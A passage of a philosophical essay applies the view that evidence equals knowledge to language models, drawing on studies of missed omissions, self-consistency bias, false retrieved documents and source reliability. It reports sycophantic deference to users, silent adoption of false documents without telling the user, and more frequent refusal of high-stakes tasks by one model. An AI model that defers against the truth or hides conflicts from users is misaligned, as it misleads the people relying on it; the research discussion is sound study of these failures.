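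It would be odd to say that such a model knows which letter is second to last just because the letter is in its window. It may know every letter in the list, and how many there are, without knowing which one is second to last. If a model's evidence is its whole window, we have to treat the two cases alike and count a sentence as equally part of the evidence wherever it appears.

### A remark the model overlooked

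Suppose the user's remark about driving across the bridge in 2020 comes early in a long conversation, and the model overlooks it and answers "2021". Under E=K, a remark the model never took in is not part of its evidence, so the answer may fit the evidence it had. Most users would find this too lenient, since the remark was in the conversation.

The philosopher Mona Simion's account of evidence supports the user's complaint. In *Evidence as Knowledge Indicators* (2024), she holds that a fact is a thinker's evidence for a claim if the thinker is in a position to know the fact and the fact raises the claim's probability on the thinker's total evidence. Someone with a table right in front of her has evidence that it is there, even if she isn't paying attention to it. If somebody has secretly put a new table in the next room, that fact is not evidence for her.

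What a thinker is in a position to know depends on what thinkers of that kind can easily take in. This excludes facts they could never process and facts hidden from them. Simion says people are expected to read the newspaper on the table, but not the letter under the doormat. When more facts are within reach than a thinker can take in at once, only the most easily available ones count as its evidence.

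The limit on quantity is meant to answer an objection Williamson made in *Knowledge and Its Limits*. Suppose someone could know any one of many truths but couldn't attend to all of them together, and in fact knows only one. Some hypothesis might be very probable given all of them but very improbable given any smaller selection. If everything she was in a position to know counted as her evidence, the hypothesis would be probable on her evidence, even though she could never take in that evidence as a whole. On Simion's account, the truths beyond her limit don't count as her evidence.

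Simion then uses an example of the same form against E=K. A detective hears that John is a butler, that John is a very nice man with an impeccable record, and that witnesses saw the only butler of that description stab the victim. Wishful thinking keeps the detective from believing the part about the stabbing, and he concludes from the rest that John is innocent. E=K seems to imply that he is justified, because he doesn't know the one thing that incriminates John.

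The example is a good one, but a defender of E=K can borrow from the reply to Kelly. The detective's conclusion may be probable given what he knows, even though he plainly handles what people tell him badly. A researcher could likewise judge that the model that overlooked the remark gave an answer that fitted its evidence, but that it reads carelessly. Separating these judgements is useful in practice because a model that misses remarks needs a different remedy from one that takes them in but gives them too little weight. Simion's account describes both as failures to respond to evidence.

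Her account is also harder to apply to models than to people, because we must first decide what kind of thinker a model is. She defines kinds by stable features such as cognitive architecture, and leaves out biases and existing beliefs. Zhang and colleagues gave a Qwen model with 4 billion weights extra training on finding items by position, and its score on questions about Python lists rose from 32.2% to 70.8%. If the kind is the general design of the network, the model was already in a position to know many of the facts it used to miss, so they were already part of its evidence. If the kind is that network with those particular weights, hardly anything it regularly misses is evidence, and the account gives nearly the same results as E=K. Simion admits to a "mild generality problem" of this sort for people. The problem is more serious for models, because retraining can change so much about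 them while leaving their basic design alone.

### Knowing what one's evidence leaves out

A model that has overlooked a remark is unlikely to know that it has. Williamson uses two examples to argue that evidence is not transparent, meaning that a thinker is not always in a position to know what her evidence does and does not include.

Suppose a visitor to a zoo sees a mule cleverly painted to look like a zebra. He believes that he saw a zebra and that this is part of his evidence. It isn't, because it's false, but he is in no position to know that. A model can make the same mistake even with a fallback claim about what a source says. Say someone alters the text about the bridge after it leaves the town's website and before it reaches the window, changing 2019 to 2021. The model concludes that the town's website gives 2021. That is false, so it isn't part of the model's evidence, and nothing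 in the window would reveal this. Only the more cautious claim that the text in the window gives 2021 is safe.

In the other example, which involves no deception, an animal takes in knowledge through several senses at once, and almost none of it is about what the animal doesn't know. To find out that its evidence lacks a certain truth, the animal would have to search everything it knows and notice that the truth isn't there. The search takes time. The animal may wait for a signal that it has found the truth and give up if none comes within five minutes, as people sometimes do when they try to remember something. While it waits, its evidence lacks the truth, but the animal doesn't yet know that.

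Language models also have trouble identifying what is missing from a text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. They gave 14 models both versions, which together averaged about 5,000 tokens, and asked for the missing lines. They scored the answers by F1, a measure that reaches 100% only if a model lists every missing line and nothing else. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on the code. A simple program could solve the task completely. The researchers also inserted lines from Harry Potter and asked three of the models to find them. All three scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code.

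Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these networks draw on earlier tokens. A model can attend to a line that is present, but a gap leaves no token to attend to. When they put "missing line" at each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also reveal where lines are missing.

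The comparison with Williamson's animal is close but not exact. The animal tries to find out what its own evidence lacks, whereas the models tried to find out what a document lacks. The two can differ because a conversation may contain a remark that isn't part of the model's evidence. But a model that reports that a contract mentions no deadline and an animal that gives up waiting both infer that something is absent because it hasn't turned up. This inference produces knowledge only if the search would have found the item if it were there.

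Those models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a similar weakness in a more practical setting. Some doctors use software that drafts notes of their consultations, and a second model, called a judge, checks each note against the transcript. The researchers made 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error and recorded how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not produce usable detection.

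The model did better at spotting omissions when it was asked to first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This replaces the question of what is missing with a series of questions about whether a particular fact is present. The more sensitive of two versions caught 36.9% of the notes with something missing and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the good ones. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, which suggests that trouble spotting omissions is more a weakness of models than of reviewing in general.

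Even finding something that is present can depend on recognising an absence. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models lists of about 128,000 tokens of random words, each containing one run of consecutive words that met certain conditions. When the researchers asked for every such run instead of any one, the right answer stayed the same, but most models became much less accurate. To know that a run is the only one, a model has to know that nothing else in the list qualifies. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception and did better when asked for every run.

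If thinkers can't always tell what their evidence includes, it is hard to see how they can follow it. Williamson answers that this counts against E=K only if another account does better. He adds that he finds it easier to observe his surroundings than his own mind, so limiting evidence to what one finds by looking inward wouldn't help. Similarly, limiting a model's evidence to its context window wouldn't ensure that the model can tell what its evidence includes. A researcher can print out the window and see exactly what is in it, but the models in these experiments often couldn't say what was missing from a text they had in full.

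### A model's own words

The model itself wrote much of the text in its context window. Under E=K, that text adds to the model's evidence about the world only where it expresses knowledge. A model that guesses "2021" and writes it down may then know that it wrote "2021", but the guess doesn't become evidence about the bridge. If it did, a model could build up its evidence by guessing, like the man watching the film who adds his predictions to the draws he has seen.

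Writing can still produce new evidence when the model is reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that letting one of the larger Qwen models write up to 256 tokens of reasoning raised its accuracy at finding items in a list by position from 63% to 94%. The list already determined the answer, but the model plausibly came to know it only by working it out. *LongSocialBench* (2026), which tests understanding of long online discussions, shows smaller gains. With the full discussion in the window, reasoning step by step raised the average score of Claude Opus 4.7 from 60.0 to 66.7 and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 51.3 to 61.2, but lowered that of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, from 42.0 to 39.9. A model that writes down a false step puts a falsehood into its own window, and whatever it builds on that step is no better supported than an answer taken from a false web page.

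Models also rely on their own first answers when these add no information. In the experiments on the latitudes of cities, Kumaran and colleagues sometimes showed the model its first answer before asking again, and sometimes replaced it with "xx". They mainly tested the version of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights. When the second prompt contained no advice and the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right. When the prompt contained no advice but the first answer was visible, Gemma was overconfident by about 21 percentage points and never changed its answer.

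Seeing which answer it picked gives a model no good reason to change its confidence in that answer. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 0.6 and then picks an option at random according to its probabilities. It has a 60% chance of picking B whether or not B is correct. Learning that it picked B therefore leaves the probability that B is correct at (0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.6.

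This calculation assumes that the model can tell how strongly it favoured B. A person who has forgotten her reasons can sensibly rely on a note in her own handwriting. But Gemma still had whatever had led to its first answer, because the question was still in the window and the weights had not changed.

Kumaran and colleagues tested other explanations, including that Gemma was simply copying. They asked it which of two numbers was even, then replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma rejected the planted answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its own answer only 8.8% of the time. The planted answer also resembles the painted mule, because the window falsely showed Gemma giving it. Gemma could tell that the answer was wrong, but nothing in the window showed that Gemma hadn't given it.

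The effect was about the same size when the researchers invented cities and put all their latitudes into the prompt, so that everything relevant was in the window. This suggests that the effect doesn't arise just because models rely more on text in the window than on facts in their weights.

Gemma's bias toward keeping an answer it could see disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told it that the answer came from a different model. Gemma then changed its mind about as often when it saw the answer (33.2%) as when it didn't (31.3%). A thinker following its evidence should give another model's answer more weight than its own random pick, because the other model's answer can carry information if that model does better than chance. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive to be consistent with oneself. GPT-4o and o1-preview, both old models by now, also stuck to answers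 they could see.

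## Retrieved documents and users' statements

Much of the text in a model's context window consists of statements by people, either in documents a search tool found or in the user's messages. Philosophers call such statements testimony. Someone who reads that a bridge reopened in 2021 may come to know that it did, which adds that proposition to her evidence. If she doesn't come to know it, she gains at most the fallback proposition that the text gives that year. So what a document adds to a model's evidence depends on when a reader can come to know a claim by reading it.

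### When a reader can learn from testimony

A reader can gain knowledge from a claim on a page only if the claim is true, she understands it, and she has no good reason to distrust the page. Normally the author also has to know the claim is true, or have copied it from someone who knew. If the author guessed a year and happened to be right, readers who trust the page don't know the year either.

Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs reasons to trust testimony in order to gain knowledge from it. David Hume thought that our confidence in witnesses comes from experience of how often they turn out to be right. Thomas Reid thought that people may believe what others tell them unless something counts against it, much as they may believe their eyes. On Hume's view, a model can learn from a web page only if it has some idea of how reliable such pages are. Training might have given it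 one, since the corpus contains many texts that confirm or correct one another. Reid's view doesn't require this, but it suits conversation among neighbours better than the web, where some people write pages to mislead. E=K is compatible with both views, because it equates evidence with knowledge but doesn't specify how people get knowledge from testimony.

Retrieved documents often disagree. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that for a quarter of open-domain questions (questions on any subject), the retrieved documents contradict each other, even when the question is unambiguous. If one page gives 2019 and another gives 2021, a reader can't know that both dates are right, and she may not know either date unless she can tell which page to trust. She can still know both fallback propositions, that one page gives 2019 and that the other gives 2021, because they are consistent with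 each other.

### The bridge example in numbers

Suppose the model doesn't know when the bridge reopened. The things it does know make 2019 the likelier year, with probability 0.8, and leave 0.2 for 2021. It then reads a page that gives 2021. Suppose also that a page of this kind would give 2021 with probability 0.95 if that were the right year, and with probability 0.05 if it were not. There are two ways in which the page could have come to give 2021:

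- The bridge reopened in 2021 and the page is right, which has probability 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19.
- The bridge reopened in 2019 and the page is wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04.

The page gives 2021, so the probability of 2021 is now 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04), or about 0.83. The model should switch to 2021 on this evidence, although the true answer is 2019.

The calculation depends on how much more likely such a page is to give 2021 when that is the right year than when it isn't. Here it is 19 times more likely. The model's initial odds were 4 to 1 for 2019, so any ratio above 4 would make 2021 the more likely year. A careless website might give 2021 with probability 0.6 if that were the right year and 0.2 if it weren't. That ratio of 3 would raise the probability of 2021 only to 0.43. A second page that also gave 2021 would raise the probability from 0.83 to 0.99 if it were as reliable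 as the original page and independent of it, but it would add nothing if its author had copied the original.

Only the fallback proposition counts as evidence in this calculation. If the page had been right and the model had come to know the year from it, the probability of 2021 would be 1. But a single page probably could not have given the model that knowledge when so much else the model knew pointed to 2019.

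Now suppose that the model retained the true date from training and knows it. The date is then part of its evidence, so 2019 has probability 1 and 2021 has probability 0. Multiplying 0 by 0.95 still gives 0, so neither this page nor a hundred like it could raise the probability of 2021. This sounds dogmatic, since people who know something should still be able to change their minds. Defenders of E=K can reply that a thinker may lose knowledge by learning something that counts against it, which philosophers call defeat. If a hundred reputable pages gave 2021, the model would have good reason to doubt its recall and would no longer know that the year was 2019. The probability of 2021 would then depend on what the model still knew, including that the pages gave 2021, and could rise from 0 to something high, which can't happen through conditionalization alone.

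E=K doesn't specify how much contrary testimony it takes to defeat a piece of knowledge. One odd page would hardly make anyone stop knowing that Paris is the capital of France. A model's knowledge of a date it learned from a couple of local news stories is easier to defeat, and reasonable people could disagree about whether one official-looking page would be enough to do so.

If a model knows a date, such calculations should start from a probability of 1, even if the model's credence is lower. Suppose a model answers "2019" in 80 of 100 repetitions. A researcher may take 0.8 as the starting probability, apply the formula and conclude that the model should now favour 2021. But 0.8 measures the model's credence. If the model knows the date, the page gives it no reason to switch unless the page defeats that knowledge.

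### The same text, genuine and forged

Take a different model, which has retained nothing about the bridge and has no leaning between the two years, and compare two sessions with it. In one session, unlike in the original example, the bridge really did reopen in 2021, and the page comes from the council's own website. In the other, the bridge reopened in 2019, and a forger wrote the page. The weights, the question and the page are the same in both sessions, down to the last character. Philosophers would call the session with the genuine page the good case and the session with the forgery the bad case. Under E=K, the model has different evidence in each:

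| | Genuine page | Forged page |
|---|---|---|
| Year the bridge reopened | 2021 | 2019 |
| What the model can learn from the page | The bridge reopened in 2021 | The text gives 2021 |
| Probability of 2021 on that evidence | 1 | 0.95 |
| Probability of 2021 if the model only thinks about the bridge, and never about what the text gives | 1 | 0.5 |

Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Descartes imagined a demon that deceived him about everything outside his own mind. In the 1980s Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen used the demon to object to the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The demon's victims have mostly false beliefs about the world, so the processes that produce them are unreliable. Yet the victims reason as carefully as we do, and their beliefs seem just as justified as ours. This objection, called the new evil demon problem, also applies to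 E=K, which implies that the victims have less evidence than we do because they know less.

The intuition behind the problem is, if anything, stronger for language models. When one person is in the good case and another is in the bad case, we may suspect that one of them could have looked harder. But two copies of a model that receive the same text compute the same numbers, and nothing in that computation could distinguish the council's page from the forgery. Machine learning researchers sometimes adopt the same standard without referring to the problem. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, hold that whether a model was right to revise an answer depends on the support available when it answered. They say that judging it by the true answer would "hold the model accountable for information it could not have used".

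Much of this also holds under E=K. True evidence can mislead, and a model that reads the forged page and knows what is written on it has evidence that makes 2021 95% probable, so its answer is false but well supported. The only disagreement is about whether the answer is as well supported as in the good case, and a difference between 0.95 and 1 seems tolerable. The difference in the bottom row of the table is much larger.

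### Kelly's objection and Williamson's reply

The bottom row is the case Kelly raised with his example of a deceived thinker who believes that there is blood on a knife and never considers whether there only appears to be. He distinguishes two intuitions about her. The first is that she has exactly the same evidence as someone who sees real blood, and Kelly allows that we may lose little or nothing by giving this up. The second is that her belief is not simply unreasonable, as it would be if she had adopted it on a whim, and he thinks giving this up would be much worse. But if her evidence includes no fallback proposition, E=K seems to imply that her belief is as unreasonable as one adopted on a whim. In the bridge example, the model that trusted a convincing page would have no better support for "2021" than if it had chosen between the two years by tossing a coin.

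One possible reply is that the thinker knows implicitly that there appears to be blood on the knife. Williamson doubts this, because a young child might think that there is blood on the knife without being able to think about appearances. His own reply distinguishes two meanings of "reasonable". A belief can be reasonable because the thinker's evidence supports it, or because she formed it through cognitive dispositions that normally produce knowledge. The deceived thinker's belief is reasonable only in the second sense, and a belief adopted on a whim is reasonable in neither.

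The two kinds of assessment can also differ in the other direction. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has described "unreasonable knowledge", in which someone's bad dispositions produce knowledge because the circumstances happen to be favorable.

Williamson thinks a good system for gaining knowledge balances caution and trust. Animals need knowledge, and any system open to gaining it will sometimes go wrong in unfavourable circumstances. A system that is too cautious gathers too little knowledge, and one that is too trusting picks up too much that isn't knowledge. This is his reply to a sceptic who might say that the best disposition is to believe nothing, since nobody can then fool you.

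A good system also gathers its evidence well. In an example of Williamson's, a man choosing whom to hire reads the CVs of candidates of his preferred race and gender much more closely than the others. He may know everything he believes, and his evidence may favour the candidate he picks, but he is at fault for how he gathered it. A model trying to find out when a bridge reopened could make a similar mistake by searching only for "bridge reopened 2021".

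### Judging a model that believes a forgery

Since the model's weights and text are the same in both sessions, it uses the same dispositions. On Williamson's reply, it therefore gets equal credit for how it read the page, which explains much of the intuition that the two copies did equally well. A developer might wonder why the difference in evidence matters, since no change to the model would remove it. It matters more to the user, because the model can pass on knowledge of when the bridge reopened only in the good case.

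The reply does not show that the model's dispositions are good. There is little doubt that they are good in the case of human sight, because eyes have a long record of producing knowledge in the surroundings where people use them. A model's habit of trusting retrieved text has no such record, and how well it works depends on where the text comes from. Suppose that a model would answer 60 of 100 questions correctly from its weights, and that a search tool supplies a page for each question. Following every page raises the number of correct answers to 90 if 90 of the pages are right, but lowers it to 30 if only 30 are.

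It is also unclear how to describe the model's disposition. A model that follows the forged council page may be disposed to trust official-looking documents, or to repeat whatever date came last in its window. Both dispositions produce the same answer about the bridge, but only the first resembles a sensible reader's. On Williamson's view, if the page is genuine, even a model that repeats any date it sees might know the year, as an instance of unreasonable knowledge. Someone who accepts E=K could avoid this odd result by denying that such a model knows the year.

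Researchers can't tell which disposition a model has from a single answer, but they can from many, by varying who makes a claim, how reliable that source is supposed to be, and how well the claim fits with what the model retained. If the model trusts better sources more and gives way less easily on things it plainly knows, its belief in a good forgery looks like an excusable mistake.

### How models respond to false documents

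In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that models often kept to memorised facts when the context contradicted them, according to *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026). More recent models more often make the opposite mistake of accepting false context. For instance, the two models that Pham Van and Tran tested mostly stopped giving the right answer after reading a false extract.

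In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and a Gemini model, on professional-level questions in health, economics and psychology. From an initial 150 questions, they kept the 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time with no document. Another model then wrote a document supporting the most plausible wrong answer to each question. In the simplest version of the test, the document was in the style of an encyclopaedia article, and the models had to choose an answer and justify it in a few sentences.

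The models chose the document's answer in most cases, and most often in psychology. The researchers also used two older sets of questions, and the models resisted the false documents most of the time in only one of them, FaithEval, whose claims are often blatantly false. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept to their own answers most often. Only about a third of all responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model would otherwise have said, and the rate was lowest in psychology.

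If the models knew the right answers, then under E=K those answers were part of their evidence, and choosing the document's answer went against that evidence unless reading the document defeated their knowledge. The documents could have done this, since they were plausible and the questions were difficult. A student who read a well-written article that contradicted her textbook might reasonably stop being sure. Alternatively, the models may have taken the task to be reading comprehension, in which case the document's answer was the right one to give, whatever they knew.

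These results also bear on Kelly's objection. Luo and colleagues had another model check both the written reasoning and the answers for signs of the conflict. The most common failure was what they call silent adoption, in which the model follows the document and never mentions a conflict. Such a model resembles Kelly's thinker, who reasons straight from the blood on the knife without considering that the knife may only look bloody. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a model that writes nothing about the source of a claim could probably still name the source if asked. Gemini and the two open models in the test mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their answers. When a model mentioned it only in its reasoning, it had the fallback proposition available but didn't give it to the user. Models that did mention the conflict to the user usually kept to the right answer,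 though Gemini and the Qwen model sometimes followed the document anyway.

When the document came with a realistic task, such as updating a personal blog or drafting an official leaflet, the models behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the others. GPT-5.4 usually did what the user asked, but corrected the false claim more often than the other models that complied. Luo and colleagues expected a sensible model to be more careful when more was at stake, when the subject was health, and when the document looked more credible. No model met all of these expectations. The last expectation is debatable, because a credible-looking document is also better evidence, so a reader may be right to trust it more even though a mistake in it can do more harm.

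### Whether a source's reliability matters

Shapira and colleagues varied the source more directly. They took multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered correctly, and added a claim supporting the wrong option that another model found most plausible. The claim came from the user, an unnamed third party, an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool. The models followed the claims of apparently credible sources far more often than the user's own belief. When the researchers gave the source a track record, such as the percentage of earlier questions it had answered correctly, the models followed it more often as the percentage rose. When the user and a better source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's.

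So the models do respond to the apparent reliability of a source, as a good disposition requires. The track records were invented, like the adviser's accuracy in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, so the models could know at most that the prompt stated them. Less sensibly, the models gave an unsupported claim more weight when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, although nothing suggested that the user was better informed. Most of them also gave the lookup tool's output almost as much weight when the user reported it as when they called the tool themselves. Such a report is still testimony, and the user may have misread the output or made it up.

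Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth, would explain some of this if models were trying to please them. To test that, Shapira and colleagues told the models in one condition that the user would see their answer, and in another that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief changed the models' answers by a similar amount in both conditions, which suggests that the models treated the belief as information and gave it too much weight.

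The models differed greatly in how readily they changed their answers in a further test, where half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from a more credible source, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. This is close to the trade-off that Williamson describes. Sonnet 5 must have accepted nearly every correction from a credible source and nearly every error too, whereas Opus 5 rejected most of both. Neither model separates good testimony from bad especially well. Because the figures combine true and false suggestions, they don't measure how much each model would gain or lose in ordinary use, where most credible sources are right.

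Attempts to make models less deferential to users also made them less likely to learn from better sources. Instructions that mentioned only the user had this effect. When Shapira and colleagues set to zero a tiny set of weights that supported deference to the user in open models, the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) describes the same range of behaviour in three small or older models. SmolLM3-3B acted as if every suggestion were fully credible, GPT-4o-mini rarely accepted even a correct one, and Qwen3-4B came closest to accepting only the correct ones.

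A model should also be readier to accept a document on subjects where its own information is likely to be out of date. Models may do the reverse. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that the best predictor of a model resisting the context was whether the fact was changeable or disputed, which predicted resistance better than how well known the fact was. For disputed facts, resistance may be reasonable. For facts that change, such as who holds an office, a retained claim may have been true when people wrote the training text and false by the time someone asks. A false claim isn't knowledge, so under E=K a model that keeps it despite an up-to-date page is ignoring evidence in favor of something that isn't evidence. The reopening date of a bridge doesn't go out of date in this way, so a model that knows it has more reason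 to stand firm.

### What a user's words give a model

Users are reliable sources on some subjects but not on others. If the user writes "I drove across the bridge in 2020", the model may come to know this, since people usually know where they have driven. But if the user has confused two bridges, the model can know only that the user said so.

The verb in a user's statement also matters. "I know that the bridge reopened in 2021" is true only if the bridge reopened in 2021, because nobody knows a falsehood. "I believe that the bridge reopened in 2021" can be true whether or not it did. A model can therefore learn something about the user from the second statement even when the user is mistaken about the bridge. From the first, it can learn only what the user claims and perhaps believes, because calling a claim knowledge doesn't make it true.

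Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested 15 models on statements of both kinds. GPT-4o rejected false claims 83.6% of the time when asked directly whether they were true, but only 72.4% of the time when the user first wrote "I know that" followed by the claim. Some shift towards the user would be reasonable if the model was unsure, since people who claim to know things are often right. But if GPT-4o knew that a claim was false, it could have deduced that the user didn't know it. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones.

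Statements about belief caused a different problem. The researchers wrote "I believe that" before a claim, then asked "Do I believe that" about the same claim. The answer is always yes. Their published study covers 24 models, and according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that...", accuracy fell by only 1.6%. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, one of the researchers, gives the example of a user who says he believes humans use only 10% of their brains and then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth and doesn't answer the question.

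A model that denies that the user holds this belief appears to go against evidence the user has just supplied. Later work suggests that models often have this evidence but answer whether the belief is true instead of whether the user holds it. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave the same task to 10 open models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. When models wrote out reasoning that checked whether the claim was true, they acknowledged 25.1% of the false beliefs, compared with 75.8% when they reasoned in other ways. With verbs such as "believe" and "think", an instruction not to check facts raised the average for false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, and an instruction to check them lowered it to 37.2%. Neither instruction could have given the models new information about what the user believed, so they were probably able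 to know it all along.

The gap between true and false claims was 28 percentage points for "believe", 49 for "am certain" and 50 for "vaguely remember". Nguyen and Salim count every failure to say yes as an error, but this is questionable for "remember". Like "know", "remember" applies only to what is true, so if the bridge reopened in 2019, nobody remembers that it reopened in 2021. A model that answers "No" to "Do I vaguely remember that the bridge reopened in 2021?" may therefore be correct on a strict reading. This may be why, under the instruction not to check facts, accuracy on false claims reached only 62.0% for that phrase, against about 81% for each of the other kinds of phrase. It can't explain the gap for "am certain", since people can be certain of falsehoods.

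Du and colleagues studied the opposite danger, that a model will accept what a user says about the world because of how the user phrases it. They turned 3,462 facts into false claims, expressed each in 19 ways, and tested 16 open models with up to 30 billion weights, using only facts that each model had already answered correctly. After a sentence such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London", they asked whether the capital was Paris and whether it was London, and counted the model as persuaded only if it said no to Paris and yes to London.

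Hesitant claims and reports of someone else's belief persuaded the models less than most other phrasings did, and claims that cited an authority persuaded them more. This is reasonable, because a brother's belief about a capital city is weaker evidence than a reference book. But claims were also more persuasive when they began with "Remember that", were in a formal style, or seemed to be addressed to a small child, none of which makes a claim more likely to be true. Sentences that began with "Suppose" were among the more persuasive too, although a model that answers "London" after such a sentence may only be answering under that supposition. Larger Llama and Gemma models were persuaded less often than smaller ones, but instruction-tuned Qwen models were easy to persuade at every size.

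## Probability on one's evidence, and how it should change

On what a model knows after reading the false page about the bridge, 2021 may be 83% or 95% probable, depending on what else the model knows. Figures like these are evidential probabilities. Williamson defines the probability of a hypothesis *h* on a thinker's evidence as

P(*h* | E) = P(*h* and E) / P(E)

Here E is the conjunction of everything the thinker knows, and P is the initial probability. Suppose that the bridge is at first equally likely to have opened in 2019, 2020 or 2021, and that all the model knows about it is that it was open by the end of 2020. That rules out 2021, so the probability that it opened in 2019 is 1/3 divided by 2/3, or 1/2.

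### Neither confidence nor frequency

This result doesn't depend on how confident the model is. The wording of the question might lead the model to put 90% on 2019, but the evidential probability would still be 1/2, so a researcher could call the model overconfident.

In *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson also denies that evidential probability is the credence a perfectly rational thinker would have with the same evidence. His example is a logical truth so complicated that almost certainly nobody is confident of it. Probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1, so on our evidence it is very probable that this one is true and nobody is confident of it. But a perfectly rational thinker could not be confident of that combination, because her confidence would make it false.

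Evidential probability also differs from frequency. If 90 of the 100 pages on a website are accurate, that is true whether or not anyone knows it, but it affects a model's evidential probabilities only if the model knows it or knows something that bears on it. A model that also knows that a prankster wrote one of the pages should trust that page less, even though the frequency is still 90 in 100.

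The definition's weak point is its reliance on P, which measures how plausible a proposition is before any evidence. Williamson gives no method for calculating P, and many Bayesians doubt that there is a fact of the matter about it. Researchers who want an evidential probability for a model have to choose P themselves, as the example does by treating three years as equally plausible. Two researchers who choose differently can agree about everything the model knows and still disagree about how confident it should be.

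Whatever P is, the probability of E given E is 1, so everything the thinker knows has probability 1, and so does everything that follows logically from it. If someone knows the result of each of 64 coin tosses but hasn't counted the heads, the correct count still has probability 1 on her evidence. So a proposition can have probability 1 even if the thinker doesn't know it or has never thought about it.

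### Betting on what one knows

Many people find it absurd that ordinary knowledge should have probability 1. Suppose a woman knows from a newspaper that a bridge reopened in 2019, and someone offers her a bet that wins her a penny if it did and loses her £1 million if it didn't. The bet has a positive expected value only if the probability of a 2019 reopening is above about 0.99999999, and hardly anything she reads in a newspaper seems to deserve that much trust. But if what she knows has probability 1, the expected value is a penny and she should accept.

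Williamson discusses a more gruesome version of this bet in *Knowledge and Its Limits*. He replies that the objection treats evidential probability as credence. A credence of 1 is absolute certainty, and someone who is absolutely certain should perhaps take the bet, but an evidential probability of 1 need not call for absolute certainty. He adds that complicated logical truths have probability 1 on any standard theory, yet nobody should stake their life on one of them to win a penny.

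The comparison with logic shows that the problem isn't unique to E=K, but it doesn't quite remove the problem. People want probabilities partly to decide what to do, so if the woman shouldn't act on the number, a critic can ask what it is for.

Some philosophers would say that she stops knowing the date once she is offered the bet, because knowledge requires more when more is at stake. Her probability then falls below 1, and she can sensibly decline. The problem is that her evidence about the bridge changes although she has learned nothing about it. A user could also take away some of a model's evidence just by saying that a life depended on the answer.

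A better reply starts from Williamson's distinction between what a thinker's evidence supports and whether the thinker has good dispositions. Suppose that of every 1,000 things a person takes herself to know, she knows 990 and the other ten are false. If she bet on each, winning a penny if it was true and losing £1,000 if it was false, she would win £9.90 and lose £10,000. She can't pick out the ten in advance, so a disposition to accept such bets is bad, even though her evidence guarantees that she will win 990 of them.

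A model that acts on a user's behalf can face the same problem. Suppose it is about to delete some files and knows that a backup exists. On its evidence, checking the backup has no chance of revealing a problem, so an expected-value calculation would favor skipping the check. But a model that never checks will eventually delete files that have no backup, because it only seemed to know that one existed. We can reasonably want a model that checks. Anyone who defends E=K this way has to accept that evidential probabilities alone don't determine how a thinker should act.

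### Losing evidence

A probability of 1 is less alarming because it need not be permanent. In an example from the tenth chapter of *Knowledge and Its Limits*, someone sees a red ball and a black ball go into an empty bag. In one version, she then repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back, and every draw is red. At first she knows that one of the balls is black. After enough red draws she no longer knows this, because she has good reason to suspect that she saw wrongly.

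To put numbers on this, suppose that, leaving aside what she knows about the colours, there was one chance in a million that both balls were red and she misperceived one of them. If one ball is black, the probability of 20 red draws in a row is 1 in 2 to the power of 20, or about 1 in 1,048,576. If both are red, it is 1. The probability that both are red after 20 red draws is therefore

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.999999 × 0.00000095) ≈ 0.51

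This figure applies only once she has lost her knowledge that one ball is black:

| Red draws so far | Probability of two red balls while she knows that one is black | Probability of two red balls once she no longer knows it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.999 |

While she still knows that one ball is black, that proposition is part of E, and the run of red draws is a very unlikely coincidence. When she stops knowing it, E contains only weaker propositions, such as that one ball looked black to her and that every draw was red. If she stops knowing it at the twentieth draw, the probability that one ball is black falls from 1 to 0.49 in a single step.

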